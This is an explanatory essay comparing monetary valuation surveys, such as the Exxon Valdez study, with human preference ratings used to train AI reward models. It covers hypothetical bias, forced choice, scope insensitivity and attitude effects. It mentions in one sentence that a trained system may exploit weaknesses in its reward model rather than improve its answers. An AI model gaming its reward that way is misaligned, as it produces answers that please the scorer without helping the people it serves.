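# Where the comparison between monetary valuation surveys and human ratings of AI outputs breaks down

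## What do valuation surveys ask of people, and what does rating AI outputs ask?

A stated preference survey infers what people value from what they say they would choose or pay, not from what they do. Economists use these surveys for things that nobody sells, such as cleaner coastal water or the survival of a species. AI developers also ask people questions to learn what they value. They show a person two chatbot replies, ask which is better, and use many thousands of these choices to train the system.

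Economists have spent decades studying how valuation surveys go wrong. People promise money they would not hand over, or name about the same sum for a small benefit as for a large one. These findings may not carry over directly to AI training, because a rater, meaning a person who judges AI outputs for training or evaluation, has no budget and nothing to pay. The rater can also read the output itself, may go on to judge thousands more, and has little at stake in any of them. Some of the economists' problems should shrink under those conditions and others may grow, but few researchers have tested which.

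### A vote on a price

Contingent valuation is the dominant kind of stated preference survey. Researchers ask people what they would pay, or accept, for a described change, often in a public good, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they paid for it. The OECD handbook *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* traces the idea to 1947 and the first application, on outdoor recreation, to 1963. By 2011 a bibliography of the method had over 7,500 entries from more than 130 countries. Researchers usually try to estimate willingness to pay (WTP), the most money a person would give up to get an improvement. Some studies ask instead for willingness to accept (WTA), the least money a person would take to go without the improvement or to put up with a loss.

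A lot of work can go into a single valuation question. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. The State of Alaska prepared to sue, and part of the loss it wanted to claim was the value of the Sound to Americans who would never go there. Economists call this passive use value, and it can't be observed in anyone's behaviour. To measure it, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues spent 18 months on a questionnaire, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys (*Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, 2003). Interviewers then visited a random sample of homes across the United States and talked with one person in each for about 40 minutes. They spent nearly half of that time explaining the spill, a programme to prevent another one, and how the household would pay for the programme.

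Under the programme, two large Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years, by which time all tankers were to have double hulls. Oil companies and households would each pay a one-time tax. This stated way of collecting the money is called the payment vehicle. Before the vote, the interviewer read out reasons other people had given for voting against the programme, such as not being able to afford it, so that nobody would feel awkward about saying no. The interviewer then asked whether the respondent would vote for the programme if it cost their household a certain amount, which was one of four assigned at random. Support was 67 percent at $10, 52 percent at $30, 51 percent at $60 and 34 percent at $120.

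A yes at $60 shows only that the programme is worth at least $60 to that person. The economists estimated people's full WTP from how support fell as the price rose and from a second vote at a higher or lower amount. Carson and colleagues put the average household's WTP at no less than $53.60 without assuming any particular shape for the spread of values. Fitting a standard statistical curve gave an average of $97, and allowing for some people who would pay nothing lowered it to $79. The estimate depends partly on the analyst's assumptions, even in a survey on this scale.

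The yes-or-no format is meant to make the question incentive compatible, which means that a truthful answer serves the respondent best. If the government can make everyone pay once it adopts the programme, a person can do no better than vote yes if they want it at $60 and no if they don't. The follow-up question generally lacks this property. The argument also needs the question to be consequential, meaning that respondents believe their answers may influence a decision they care about. Economists reused the template after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. Broadwell (2017) describes a prevention programme presented as fully effective insurance against another spill, with a vote on a one-time household tax.

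Choice experiments, which are closely related to contingent valuation, ask people to choose repeatedly among options that differ in listed attributes. This task is closer in form to what raters of AI outputs do, but the attributes usually include a price.

### A choice between two answers

The rater's basic task is pairwise comparison, judging which of two outputs to the same prompt is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations between crowdworkers and chatbots. Someone asked whether the chatbot knew who the South African president was. One model gave only a name, Jacob Zuma. Another, GPT-4, named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The rater may have known who the president was, or may have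 liked the fuller and more careful reply, and a record of the choice doesn't show which.

People rating AI outputs were given no price, programme or long briefing. Many prompts have no right answer. In his lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert shows two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. One rhymes steadily and the other is looser and a little funnier, but no fact makes either one the right choice.

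Rating formats for AI outputs vary. PRISM participants scored each reply from 1 to 100, so pairwise preferences have to be inferred by comparing scores. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a more common format is a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with five points if ties are allowed. Early work at the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no tie option. Developers generally reduce these answers to a choice of A or B before training, which keeps the ordinal data (which option is better) but discards any cardinal data the scale held (how much better it is).

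Most people who rate AI outputs do it as a job. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular language models, usually through specialist vendors and under detailed written instructions. A smaller contract costs around $500,000 and runs for about six weeks. Ordinary users also contribute when they choose between two replies in an app or click thumbs up or thumbs down. AI models now supply some of the judgments, and the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest systems is not public.

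### From choices to a score

A reward model is a model trained on ratings to score outputs, and its scores then serve to train an AI system. The standard recipe assumes that each answer has a hidden value r, and that raters choose the answer with the higher value more often, though not always. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns that assumption into a probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

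Suppose answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. Raters should then pick A about 73 times in 100, since 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result because only the difference matters, so a reward score has no natural zero.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a trained language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They train it on pairs that raters have judged, adjusting it so that the formula gives high probability to the raters' choices. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B, so the choices that the model rated least likely change it the most. Developers then train the AI system itself to produce answers with high scores, and commonly subtract a penalty when it moves far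 from its earlier behaviour. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the system may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of giving better answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The statistics used to fit reward models are close to those of the oil spill survey. Carson and colleagues note that a binary choice model such as a probit can handle their votes, and the simplest reward model is fitted by logistic regression, which is very similar to a probit. Both methods treat a yes-or-no answer as a noisy sign of a hidden quantity. In the survey, that quantity is measured in dollars because each vote came with a dollar amount. A reward score has no outside unit, and the gap between two answers' scores shows only how reliably raters prefer one to the other.

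### How valuation surveys go wrong

The OECD handbook reviews the main failures that economists have found in stated preference surveys:

- Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the payment is real.
- Scope insensitivity is stated value that hardly changes when the amount of the good changes.
- Yea-saying is agreeing to a stated price because saying no would be embarrassing.
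- Protest answers are refusals or zeros from people who object to the tax or the institution, not to the good.
- Free riding and strategic answers are misstatements meant to secure the good while others pay for it.
- Warm glow is payment for the moral satisfaction of giving, whatever the size of the cause.
- Anchoring is the pull of the first amount mentioned on the answers that follow.
- Order effects are changes in value or ranking that depend on which item people consider first.
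- The WTP–WTA gap is the tendency to demand far more money to give a thing up than one would pay to get it.

Some of these problems are large. In one review, the ratio of hypothetical to actual payment mostly fell between 1.3 and 14. Another review, covering 45 studies, found that WTA was on average about seven times as high as WTP. Economists disagree about how far good survey design can fix them. The evidence on scope, for instance, looks better than the early critics suggested. In a 1998 review of tests that asked different groups to value different amounts of a good, 31 studies found that stated values responded to the amount and 4 did not.

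### The two tasks side by side

| | Contingent valuation | Rating AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| What the person judges | A described change, such as ten years of escort ships, that does not yet exist | Two or more finished texts on the screen |
| Who pays whom | The household would pay, through a tax or a bill | The developer pays the rater, often through a vendor; app users rate unpaid |
| What the answer decides | Whether the programme should go ahead at that price, as far as the respondent knows | Which text counts as better in the training data |
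| How often the person answers | Once or twice, after a long briefing | From about twenty times to several thousand |
| How the data are used | Economists estimate average WTP and add it up over a population | Developers fit a reward model and train an AI system to score well on it |

The figures for how often raters answer come from two very different projects. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 PRISM ratings from 1,396 people, about 21 each. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) collected over 25,000 judgments from five raters, an average of over 5,000 each.

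The difference in the last row of the table is larger than it may seem. An economist who surveys people about Prince William Sound wants a value for that place, while a developer who collects ratings of the goldfish poem mostly needs them to train a reward model that can score answers no rater has seen. A habit that raters show across many comparisons, such as favoring long replies, can therefore affect the system's answers to prompts that no rater saw.

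### Why compare them, and when a failure carries over

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF is a hybrid of survey research and content moderation. They find that, as survey research, it falls short of established standards on basics such as defining whose views it samples and checking that the questions measure what they should. They also point out that developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour. Nobody told the Alaska respondents what to value, whereas raters partly report their own views and partly apply the developer's rules.

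Others have borrowed particular tools and findings. Whitfill and Slocum took their question from experimental economics, asking raters what they would pay for the better answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research to argue that some ratings reflect no stable preference. Question wording matters here, as it does in surveys. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports one experiment, using a simulated decision task, in which rewording the question to fit one theory of how people choose improved the reward function learned from the answers, but rewording it to fit a rival theory gave no consistent gain.

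Borrowing economists' terms can mislead, though. Chen and colleagues compare what PRISM participants said mattered to them with how they scored actual replies, and call the first stated preferences and the second revealed preferences. The comparison is useful because it shows that features the questionnaire never mentioned, such as length and formatting, were at least as strongly associated with the scores as text measures of the qualities it did mention. But economists normally infer revealed preferences from choices in which people gave something up, such as money or an afternoon's travel, and PRISM participants gave up nothing by scoring one reply above another. Ratings are more concrete than answers to a general questionnaire but involve less sacrifice than purchases, so findings about questionnaires or purchases should be applied to ratings with care.

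A survey failure carries over to ratings only if its cause is also present in rating, however similar or different the two formats are. Order effects, for example, don't depend on money or a public good. They require only an earlier item that influences the judgment of a later one, and raters see many such items. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), a study of how collection methods change training data, cites an experiment in which people labelled texts as hate speech or offensive language. It reports 39.3 percent hate speech and 33.8 percent offensive language for one order of the two questions, and the reverse pattern for the other.

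The gap between willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) probably does not arise because the payments are imaginary, since the review of 45 studies found it no smaller when people dealt in real goods. A leading explanation is that people feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. This could affect ratings of AI outputs even though they involve no price, depending on whether a rater treats one of the two answers as something they already have.

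The causes of problems in valuation surveys are often disputed. For scope insensitivity, the OECD lists warm glow, vague descriptions of the good, and a small mental budget for "the environment" that people will not exceed. A rater who can see both texts doesn't rely on a vague description and has no budget to exhaust, but might still feel a warm glow from favouring the answer that sounds more caring. The prediction for ratings therefore depends on which explanation is right, and it still needs to be tested on raters. If raters do ignore how large a difference is, the cause may also be something valuation surveys never had, such as a form that accepts only A or B.

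## Does taking away the price take away hypothetical bias?

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they really pay. Research on choice experiments suggests that much of it comes from people saying too readily that they would buy something at all. Raters of AI outputs name no payment, but the missing price protects against this bias less than the forced choice does, because a rater who has to pick one of two answers never faces the question of whether to buy. The forced choice doesn't protect against bias when a developer asks about one answer at a time, or if people care about different things when nothing is at stake.

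### How large the bias is

Economists usually measure hypothetical bias by dividing the hypothetical payment by the real one, so a ratio of 1 means no bias. In 2001, List and Gallet pooled 29 experimental studies and concluded that people overstate their values by a factor of about three. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, pooled 28 studies with 83 comparisons and found a mean ratio of 2.60 but a median of only 1.35. The ratios ranged from 0.76 to 25.08, and a few very large ones pulled up the mean. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2019), in *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, found the same pattern in 87 studies with 462 comparisons, with a mean of 2.11 and a median of 1.41. At that median, people paid about 70 percent of what they said they would pay.

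The reviews differ partly because they include different studies. Murphy and colleagues found 59 studies that reported both a hypothetical and a real value, and kept fewer than half. They dropped studies of willingness to accept, studies that reported only the share of people saying yes, and studies that used different methods for the two values. They also showed how much a single study can affect a review's results. List and Gallet had only eight observations on willingness to accept, and two of these, both from one study, had ratios at least 17 times the mean of the others. That study used an open question for the hypothetical value and an auction for the real one, so its ratios may reflect the change of method as well as hypothetical bias.

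The averages also depend on how many of the surveys tried to prevent the bias. One common technique is "cheap talk", a script warning respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay. Another is to ask respondents afterwards how certain they are of their answers. Atozou and colleagues found a mean ratio of 1.42 in the comparisons that used such a technique and 2.52 in the rest. The amount at stake also seems to matter, since Murphy and colleagues found that the bias grew with the sum people named.

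For AI ratings, the most relevant question is whether asking people to choose reduces hypothetical bias. Penn and Hu's *Understanding hypothetical bias* (2018) analysed 131 studies and found less bias in choice experiments. Murphy and colleagues had earlier found less bias in choice-based questions generally. Other reviews report conflicting results, including one that found indirect methods such as choice experiments overstated willingness to pay more than direct questions did.

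*Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) covers only choice experiments. It reviews 57 studies that compared hypothetical choices with more realistic ones. Nearly twice as many studies found some bias as found negligible bias, but the results varied a lot by field. Of 18 studies of consumer goods, 11 found strong evidence of bias, while 7 of 10 health studies found little or none. The reviewers suspect that patients and doctors take questions about health more seriously than shoppers take questions about consumer goods.

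Economists also disagree about what "hypothetical bias" covers, and Carson and Groves are among those who think the term is poorly defined. In the second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues propose a broad definition: any deviation in a chosen measure that arises because people chose in a hypothetical setting instead of a more realistic one. That definition doesn't require money to be involved, so it includes any difference between the choices raters make and those they would make if they needed the answer themselves.

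### Buying a steak and paying for a better one

Total willingness to pay is the most a person would pay for a product rather than go without it. Marginal willingness to pay is the extra they would pay for an improvement, such as a more tender steak. A hypothetical setting can inflate total willingness to pay without inflating marginal willingness to pay.

Lusk and Schroeder (2004), in *Are Choice Experiments Incentive Compatible?*, had one group of consumers make hypothetical choices among beef ribeye steaks of differing quality and another group make the choices with real payment. Both groups could decline to buy. The hypothetical answers overstated how often people would buy a steak, and therefore overstated total willingness to pay. The extra amount people would pay for better quality generally did not differ statistically between the groups.

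Alfnes and Steine's *None-Of-These Bias in Hypothetical Choice Experiments* reports in more detail a similar result from a Norwegian experiment with salmon. Over four nights in February 2004, 114 fish-eaters walked past pairs of 400-gram fillets laid on ice, each with a posted price. The fillets differed in colour, which shoppers take as a sign of flavour and freshness. For each pair, participants marked which fillet they wanted to buy, or "none of these". At the end, each participant drew one pair at random and had to buy the fillet they had marked, if any, with the 300 kroner (about $43) they had received for taking part. The same people also made ten hypothetical choices between photographs of fillets.

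People turned the fish down far less often when they didn't have to pay. In the ten hypothetical choices, 7 of the 114 participants marked "none of these" at least eight times. In the two rounds of ten real choices, 32 and 24 did. Nine people refused nearly all the real fillets after never refusing a photographed one.

The WTP estimates followed the same pattern. For a fairly pale fillet, total WTP was 116 kroner per kilogram in the real choices and 166 in the hypothetical ones. For a redder fillet, it was 157 and 213. People overstated the value of each fillet by around 50 kroner, but the premium for the redder one rose only from 41 kroner to 47. Alfnes and Steine could not distinguish that rise from chance.

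This doesn't prove that the premium was free of bias. The estimates of how strongly people responded to price were imprecise, so the experiment could have missed a substantial overstatement. Each participant made both kinds of choice and may have tried to be consistent, which would hide some of the bias. In a broader test, Alfnes and Steine checked whether the same preferences fitted both sets of choices. The data were compatible with that for the full sample, but not for the 99 people who chose a fillet at least once in the real rounds.

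In another beef experiment, participants first made hypothetical choices after a cheap talk script, and then chose again with real money. They chose the better beef, from cattle fattened before slaughter, in 76 percent of the hypothetical choices and 67 percent of the real ones. The estimated weights on the beef's attributes differed between the two rounds, but people significantly overstated their WTP only for hygiene, not for tenderness, leanness or freshness.

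Haghani and colleagues report that many studies across several fields found bias in total willingness to pay but not in the trade-offs between attributes. But in experiments on apples, tea and novel foods, hypothetical choices overstated the marginal values of attributes.

### Why a forced choice cancels part of the bias

Some simple algebra shows how total and marginal WTP can come apart. Suppose that a shopper gets this much utility, or benefit, from buying a product:

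utility of buying = a + b·q − c·p

Here q is the product's quality and p is its price, while b and c are the weights the shopper puts on them. The remaining term, a, is a general inclination to buy that depends on neither. Walking away gives a utility of zero. The shopper's total WTP is the price at which buying and walking away are equally good:

total WTP = (a + b·q) / c

One extra unit of quality is worth b/c.

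If a = 0, b = 1, c = 0.5 and q = 3, total WTP is 3/0.5, or $6. If a hypothetical setting raises a to 1 and changes nothing else, total WTP becomes 4/0.5, or $8, which is a third too high. The value of one unit of quality is still 1/0.5, or $2. The steak and salmon results roughly follow this pattern.

Next, suppose a rater has to choose between two AI outputs, A and B, that have no price. The utility of A is a + b·q(A) and the utility of B is a + b·q(B). The choice depends on the difference:

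utility of A − utility of B = b·(q(A) − q(B))

There is no price term because neither output has a price, and the inclination a cancels because it adds the same amount to both sides. If b is 1 and A is better by one unit, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A about 73 percent of the choices, whether a is 0 or 10. The inclination would also cancel if a shopper had to take one of two priced steaks.

Yea-saying cancels for the same reason. A respondent who says yes to avoid an awkward refusal has, in effect, a higher value of a, but a rater choosing between A and B has no agreeable answer to pick. A habit of picking whichever output appears first would not cancel, because it favours only one side. A developer can, however, shuffle the order so that the habit favours A and B equally often.

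The argument assumes that a hypothetical setting changes only a. It could change other parts of the formula, with different results:

| What the hypothetical setting changes | Effect on stated WTP | Effect on a forced choice between unpriced outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The inclination to buy, a, rises | Total too high, marginal unchanged | None |
| The weight on price, c, falls | Total and marginal both too high | None |
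| The weights on some qualities change | Total and marginal wrong for those qualities | The other output may win |
| Choices become more or less random | None, once the analyst takes ratios of weights | The winner's share of the votes changes |

Economists have proposed causes of hypothetical bias that would act on each row. Haghani and colleagues list yea-saying, neglecting one's budget, wanting to look good to the researcher, and making little effort when the answer has no consequences. There is no consensus on which of these matters most, so it is also unsettled how much of the bias a forced choice removes.

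The second row also matters if a developer puts the price back, as Whitfill and Slocum did. The amount a rater would pay to get the better of two answers is a marginal value, so a still cancels. But if raters care less about imaginary money than real money, c falls and every stated amount is too high.

### When people weigh the options differently

A change in the weights raters put on different qualities is the most serious threat to the argument, because it can reverse their choice. Survey researchers have found such changes most often where an option has a moral side. Haghani and colleagues describe an experiment by Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter that compared hypothetical and real choices about contributions to a wildlife campaign and a voucher for the participant's own use. Hypothetical choices overstated marginal WTP for the wildlife campaign but not for the voucher. The experimenters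 suggest that people enjoy seeing themselves as good, and a hypothetical choice lets them do so without giving anything up. Alfnes and Steine likewise warn that their result for the colour of salmon, which is uncontroversial, may not hold for fair trade or animal welfare.

Information can also affect real choices differently from hypothetical ones. In a study of food additives that Haghani and colleagues review, facts about health risks influenced hypothetical choices more, while facts about flavour influenced the choices of people who had to buy and eat the food.

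Something similar could happen with AI outputs. Suppose answer A is one unit more accurate than answer B, and B is one unit warmer. If people who need the answer give accuracy a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 0.5, A wins by half a unit, and about 62 percent of them choose it. If raters, who don't need the answer, give warmth a weight of 1.5 instead, B wins by half a unit, and only about 38 percent choose A. This bias occurs without a price, and forcing raters to choose between the answers doesn't remove it. The numbers are invented, but the wildlife experiment gives a reason to look for this effect in replies about charity, illness or grief before replies about spreadsheets.

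The bias could also make people understate a value. In most transport studies that found bias, people understated the value of saving time. In one laboratory experiment, participants valued avoiding a wait 70 percent as much in hypothetical choices as in choices where they really had to wait. In another, people paid more to avoid an unpleasant food when they would really have had to eat it. A common explanation is that people in a calm state underestimate how much they will dislike something. A rater who never has to live with an answer's results might similarly underestimate the nuisance of a wrong instruction.

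In the review by Haghani and colleagues, the studies closest to an unpriced forced choice are two on escape routes. Students chose how to leave a building in hypothetical scenarios, and the researchers compared these choices with ones made in a more realistic exercise. There was no price and no way of opting out. These were the only two of the 14 transport studies to find no significant bias. This fits the algebra, but it is weak evidence because the second study reused the data from the first, and the pictures in the hypothetical scenarios may have made some features of a route stand out more than they would in a real building. Haghani and colleagues say that more research is needed to establish whether choices without money are less prone to the bias.

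A developer could test the inference directly by adapting the salmon design. Participants would bring their own questions and choose between pairs of answers, knowing they would have to use one of the answers they picked. They would also judge other pairs without having to use any of the answers. If the weights they gave to accuracy, warmth and length did not differ between the two conditions, the case for trusting a forced choice would be much stronger.

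### When choices become more or less random

A hypothetical setting can also change how closely people's choices follow their preferences. The evidence doesn't clearly show that people choose more carelessly when nothing depends on the answer. In the salmon experiment, the hypothetical choices were slightly less random than the real ones. To fit the hypothetical choices, Alfnes and Steine had to multiply the weights by between 1.14 and 1.23, depending on the sample, although they could not calculate a margin of error for that figure. Haghani and colleagues find that differences in randomness between hypothetical and real choices are among the most consistent results in the literature.

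A multiplier of 1.2 would raise the share choosing the better output in the earlier example from 73 to 77 percent. Most people would still choose the same output. A reward model trained on the choices would put the two outputs 1.2 points apart instead of 1. If every gap grew by the same factor, it would hardly matter, because reward scores have no fixed unit.

The reward model's scores become misleading when the randomness differs between kinds of task. Suppose raters judge computer code carefully but skim poems, and skimming halves the multiplier. An improvement that would earn a full point in code then earns a poem only half a point, because raters choose the better poem just 62 percent of the time. The reward model can't distinguish a small difference in quality from a large one that raters barely noticed.

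Economists remove this distortion by dividing one weight by another from the same set of choices, which cancels the common multiplier. They usually divide by the weight on price. Haghani and colleagues point out that analysts can use the trade-off between two other attributes when there is no price. For AI ratings, that could mean estimating how much extra warmth makes up for a given loss of accuracy, separately for medical questions and for poems. Comparing the two estimates could show whether raters' priorities had changed or only their attention.

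### When there is only one answer to judge

The protection from a forced choice disappears when a person judges a single output. Someone deciding whether to click thumbs up is much like a shopper deciding whether to buy. They compare a + b·q with some threshold, and there is no second output to cancel a. An answer that gets a thumbs up half the time when a is 0 will get one 73 percent of the time when a is 1.

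In priced surveys, this readiness to say yes can be very large. Haghani and colleagues cite an experiment on donations to restore land after wildfires, in which people agreed to give about three times as often when the donation was hypothetical. A thumbs up costs nothing, so the same readiness could inflate approval of AI outputs, but there is no later payment to check it against.

The inflation can distort a ranking of answers when some people are more generous than others, because users of an app usually judge different answers. It would do little harm if everyone were equally generous. Suppose a generous user, with an a of 1, sees a borderline answer, and a strict user, with an a of 0, sees one that is half a unit better. The weaker answer has a 73 percent chance of a thumbs up, and the better one has a 62 percent chance. A reward model that treats the clicks as comparable will rank the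 weaker answer higher.

Scores on a scale like PRISM's, which ran to 100, fall somewhere in between. If a generous person adds ten points to everything, comparisons among that person's own scores don't change. The added points matter when the developer compares scores from different people, or when someone gives a good reply 95 and has almost no room left for a better one.

An option to reject both outputs would also bring back a, the general inclination to accept, as "none of these" did for the salmon. In the simple model, a would change how often raters reject the pair, but not the odds of A against B among those who choose. A developer could therefore use the comparisons while treating the rejection rate with more suspicion. Leaving the option out avoids that problem but loses some information, because a choice between two bad answers then looks the same as a choice between two good ones.

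## Were survey answers in dollars ever more than attitudes?

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argue in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* that when people say what they would pay to save a species, they are expressing how strongly they like or dislike the idea, rather than what the species is worth to them. They reject the usual assumption in research on hypothetical bias that a dollar answer is a true value with some error added. If they are right, asking for ratings instead of dollars removes only the errors that came from using dollars, and errors that come from the attitude itself should also appear in ratings of AI outputs. The evidence for this view is better for distant causes, such as birds and coral reefs, than for things people have bought or used.

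### Dollars as an expression of liking

Psychologists define an attitude as a tendency to evaluate something with some degree of favour or disfavour. The core of an attitude is an emotional response. An economic preference has to meet stricter conditions; for example, it shouldn't change with the description of the options.

Kahneman and Ritov tested whether dollar answers behave like other expressions of attitude. They showed 1,441 visitors to the Exploratorium in San Francisco 37 short headlines about public issues, each with a proposed remedy. One was about pollution threatening the peregrine falcon. Each visitor answered only one type of question: how much they would pay, how strongly they supported the remedy politically, how important the problem was, or how much satisfaction they would get from contributing.

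The researchers then ranked the issues by the average answer to each question. The ranking by WTP correlated .84 with the ranking by political support and .76 with the ranking by importance, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The WTP ranking had a reliability of .87, which is the correlation expected with a WTP ranking from another sample of the same size. The ranking by political support therefore matched the WTP ranking almost as well as a second WTP survey would have.

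Jurors' awards followed the same pattern, although jurors spend none of their own money. In a study by Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 899 adults eligible for jury service judged cases from a set of 28 about people injured by a company's product. Separate groups rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, rated how severely it deserved punishment, or set punitive damages in dollars. The ranking of cases by dollar awards correlated .92 with the ranking by punishment ratings and .80 with the ranking by outrage ratings.

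Longer surveys gave similar results to short headlines, which may invite superficial answers. Payne and colleagues had 190 people complete five valuation surveys of realistic length, on subjects such as wolves and air quality in the Grand Canyon. Rankings from the different questions correlated between .67 and 1.00. Within each person's own answers, the correlation between dollars and ratings was weaker, with a median of .51.

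Kahneman and colleagues summarise the pattern in a simple equation:

X = A + S + e

X is the answer, A is the attitude that all the questions share, S is whatever is specific to one question, and e is error. The jury research gives examples of S. The severity of the injury affected punishment ratings and dollar awards but not outrage. The size of the company affected only the dollar awards, since a sum that would ruin a small firm may hardly affect a large one. These differences were real but small compared with the shared attitude.

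If the equation also holds for AI ratings, A is how much the rater likes a reply overall, and S is what a particular question, such as "Which reply is more accurate?", adds to that. A developer who asks separately about accuracy, helpfulness and tone may then get much the same answer to all three questions.

These correlations don't rule out the economists' view, because people with well-defined economic preferences would also tend to pay more to solve problems they consider important. The two accounts differ more clearly in their predictions about the size of the dollar amounts and how those amounts change when the description or the context changes.

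### Why dollars are noisier than ratings

An importance scale from 0 to 6 has fixed ends, but an open-ended dollar scale has only a zero. Psychologists who use unlimited scales to study sensations such as loudness usually start with a reference sound and tell everyone what number (the modulus) to give it. An open-ended willingness-to-pay question has no modulus, so people have to choose their own units.

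Suppose two people feel the same about three causes. One offers $5, $10 and $20, and the other offers $50, $100 and $200. Their amounts have the same order and ratios, but the second person contributes ten times as much to the average. On a scale from 0 to 6, neither person could move the average that much.

Kahneman and colleagues measured how much of the variation in people's answers came from differences between the issues or cases, rather than from differences between people and other noise. They then replaced each person's answers with ranks, which removes personal units.

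| Question | Share of variation due to the issue or case | Share after ranking each person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| WTP for public issues | 4% | 23% |
| Political support | 8% | 26% |
| Satisfaction from contributing | 12% | 26% |
| Importance | 16% | 28% |
| Dollar awards by jurors | 6% | 51% |
| Outrage | 29% | 42% |
| Severity of punishment | 49% | 58% |

The dollar answers contained about as much information as the ratings, but people used different units, which hid most of it. Taking logarithms, which reduces the influence of very large numbers, raised the share for jurors' awards from 6 to 42 percent.

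Averaging over many people also hides the noise. In the jury study, where about 107 people judged each case on each question, the reliability of the rankings was .89 for dollar awards, only slightly below the .96 for outrage and .98 for punishment. For simulated juries of 12, the reliability of dollar awards fell to .42. AI developers often have only one or a few judgments of each pair of outputs, so they benefit more than a large survey does from avoiding an open-ended scale. Collecting dollar values for AI outputs, as Whitfill and Slocum did, risks bringing back some of this noise.

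Even when a rating scale has fixed ends, people use it differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares experts' aesthetic judgments in two formats. When experts scored items one at a time, their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and one expert gave the lowest or highest possible score 10 percent of the time while another did so 81 percent of the time. The experts agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs, with correlations between each expert's ranking and the group's ranging from .78 to .92, compared with .71 to .87 for single scores.

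A pairwise comparison works like the ranking in the last column of the table, because a rater only has to say which output is better. If the form allows ties, personal units can affect the answers again, because each rater decides how small a difference counts as a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged the same 120 pairs of AI answers. Their agreement was .47, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In 63 percent of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed fairly well.

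Anchoring should also weaken when raters don't have to produce a number. In one experiment, people first said whether they would pay more or less than a given amount to save 50,000 seabirds a year, and then named their own figure. The average was $20.30 after a starting figure of $5 and $143.12 after one of $400. Starting figures also swayed people's estimates of the height of the tallest redwood in California, so the effect isn't specific to money. A rater who scores outputs from 1 to 100 might still be anchored by the last score, but a rater choosing between A and B has no number to start from.

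### What remains when the dollars go

The attitude account predicts that framing effects will persist, because people respond to their mental picture of a thing, which a different description can change. Meat appeals more when it is described as "95% fat-free" than when it is described as having 5 percent fat. In *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, people also offered somewhat more to deal with a threat to health or the environment when humans had caused it than when nature had. The experiment on the order of questions about hate speech and offensive language showed that ratings without money are open to similar influences.

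Kahneman and colleagues explain scope insensitivity in the same way. When people judge a large group of similar things, they tend to picture a typical member and respond to that. In the best-known example, Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Each group probably pictured a similar exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers, so the number of birds had little effect on their answers.

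People do take numbers into account when the numbers stand out and are easy to interpret, but they often combine them wrongly. If people value each dolphin three times as highly as each animal of a less popular species with the same population, a further 25 percent decline should matter three times as much for the dolphins. But when Kahneman and Ritov varied both the species and the decline, a larger decline raised people's responses by about the same amount whatever the species. This happened both when people divided a $40 contribution and when they simply rated importance, so the error doesn't depend on asking for money.

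Something similar could happen when raters judge the harm in AI outputs. A rater reading medical advice may picture one patient who is harmed by following it. Advice that would hurt one patient in ten might then seem hardly worse than advice that would hurt one in a thousand. This is an inference from the survey research, and a developer could test it by giving raters the same advice with different stated risks, first to separate groups and then side by side.

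### The economists' reply

Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, disputes that scope insensitivity is unavoidable. The groups in the bird study also read that the deaths amounted to "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population, and Carson argues that professional ecologists might have treated the three cases as similar too. When Hanemann repeated the study with 1% and 10% of the population at risk, willingness to pay differed substantially. But this result fits either explanation, because a percentage is easier to judge than a count.

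Most tests find that stated values respond to the amount of a good, and Carson cites 30 of them. In two large surveys, one on pollution off Los Angeles and one on an Australian conservation zone, people valued the larger good almost twice as much as the smaller one. Kahneman and colleagues object that the larger good in Los Angeles added bald eagles and peregrine falcons to two obscure kinds of fish. People may have offered more for better-loved animals, with little regard for how many species they were saving.

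The remaining dispute is about how much WTP should rise with the amount of the good. In a study of drinking water, a 600-fold increase in the risk to be removed raised WTP only about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. Kahneman and colleagues think economic theory cannot explain such a small increase. Carson replies that people often value extra amounts of a good less than the first, and that they may doubt whether a government would deliver a very large project. He accepts that surveys still do badly with low-probability risks, and raters asked to judge rare harms may do badly too.

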